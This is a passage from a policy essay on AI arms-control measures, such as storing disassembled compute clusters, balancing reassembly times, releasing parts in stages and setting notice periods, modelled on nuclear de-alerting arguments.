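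Training time is the same for both sides, so it doesn't affect the lead, but it determines how long they have to call off the race. When training takes 116 days, the slower side notices on day 5 and has 138 days before its rival finishes. A 60-day response would leave 78 days to spare, so the slower side can negotiate or apply pressure before it decides whether to reconnect its own cluster. When training takes three days, only 25 days remain, which is too short for that response to work, and the slower side's best protection is to have started already. The situation becomes a race when reassembly and training together take less time than detection and response.

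A lead also matters only if it brings a useful advantage. Gan assumes in one example that a leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, and a lead of 35 days is far short of that. But progress in the same model speeds up as AI does more of the research, so the last three months bring as much progress as the first 15. A 35-day lead would therefore matter much more near the end. If neither side could control the resulting system, finishing first would bring no benefit, though frightened governments might think otherwise.

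Cluster size can matter more than reassembly speed. A side with twice as many accelerators would train in 58 days instead of 116, a bigger difference than the 30-day gap in reassembly time. Rivals with more equal computing power may also have less time. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

Delay brings two further dangers. Karas warned that a longer path to nuclear use might encourage one side to move quickly and present the other with a fait accompli. In the AI case, a government might reconnect its cluster first and then offer to negotiate. Schelling worried that separated weapons give an enemy more targets, because destroying the warhead, the missile or the transport between them is enough to disable the weapon. Two or three lorries carrying 350,000 transceivers would be a similar target, and if sales are controlled,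 an attack on them could delay a rival's full network for years.

### Rules that slow a race

Equal reassembly times help most. Karas called this "timing equivalence" and held that any plan for taking weapons off alert also needs a plan for putting them back. The parties could calculate both times with the same assumptions about crews, then have the faster side store more parts. If that side also stored its switches, its technicians would have to remount and recable 3,472 of them. Full rehearsals would defeat the purpose by training the crews, but inspectors could time a few technicians on a sample of 1,000 modules. The parties also have to balance the computing power of the clusters, or one side will make up the time it loses in reassembly by training its models faster.

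Staged release lets a worried government respond without reconnecting everything. In *One Hundred Nuclear Wars*, Blair, Esin and colleagues (2011) simulated American and Russian forces that were off alert and divided into two groups. Single-warhead missiles in silos could be ready within hours, and the other forces within days to weeks. Enough of the first group survived an attack to deter one, so neither side had to rush the second group back into service. An AI agreement could likewise divide each store into ten lots, each enough to connect 10,000 accelerators. If the limit were 10^27 operations, 10,000 accelerators working alone would need more than three years to reach it, so a government could open one lot as a warning without getting much closer to the limit. If the limit were 10^24, one lot would be too large, because the same accelerators could reach it in 28 hours.

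Matching rules can limit how far a race goes. Schelling suggested that rivals rebuilding their nuclear weapons might agree to stop at small arsenals, using the inspections already in place. For AI, the parties could agree in advance that if one side opens one lot, the other may open a lot of equal computing power but no more, while inspectors count both. Banning a matching response would be a mistake because, in Gan's model, each side is less likely to cheat if it expects the other to restart its own development once it finds out.

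A notice period lets members tell a lawful withdrawal from a breach. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to rival the members, they should be free to respond by the time it could build a frontier data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. This notice period is fairly short, as nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer ones.

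Four months would still be enough to calm the race in the example. If a custodian keeps the parts until the notice ends, the margin is 122 + 27 + 116 − 60 = 205 days, with no time needed for detection. The custodian could also release the slower side's parts 30 days before the faster side's, so both clusters are ready on the same day. This works only if the custodian physically controls the parts.

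Schelling complained that people were proposing to separate warheads from missiles before anyone had carefully simulated the logistics. For AI clusters, the two governments could run such a simulation on paper before signing an agreement, using real floor plans, crew numbers and stocks of spares. This would reveal unequal reassembly times while the governments could still correct them, without giving either side's technicians practice at reassembly.
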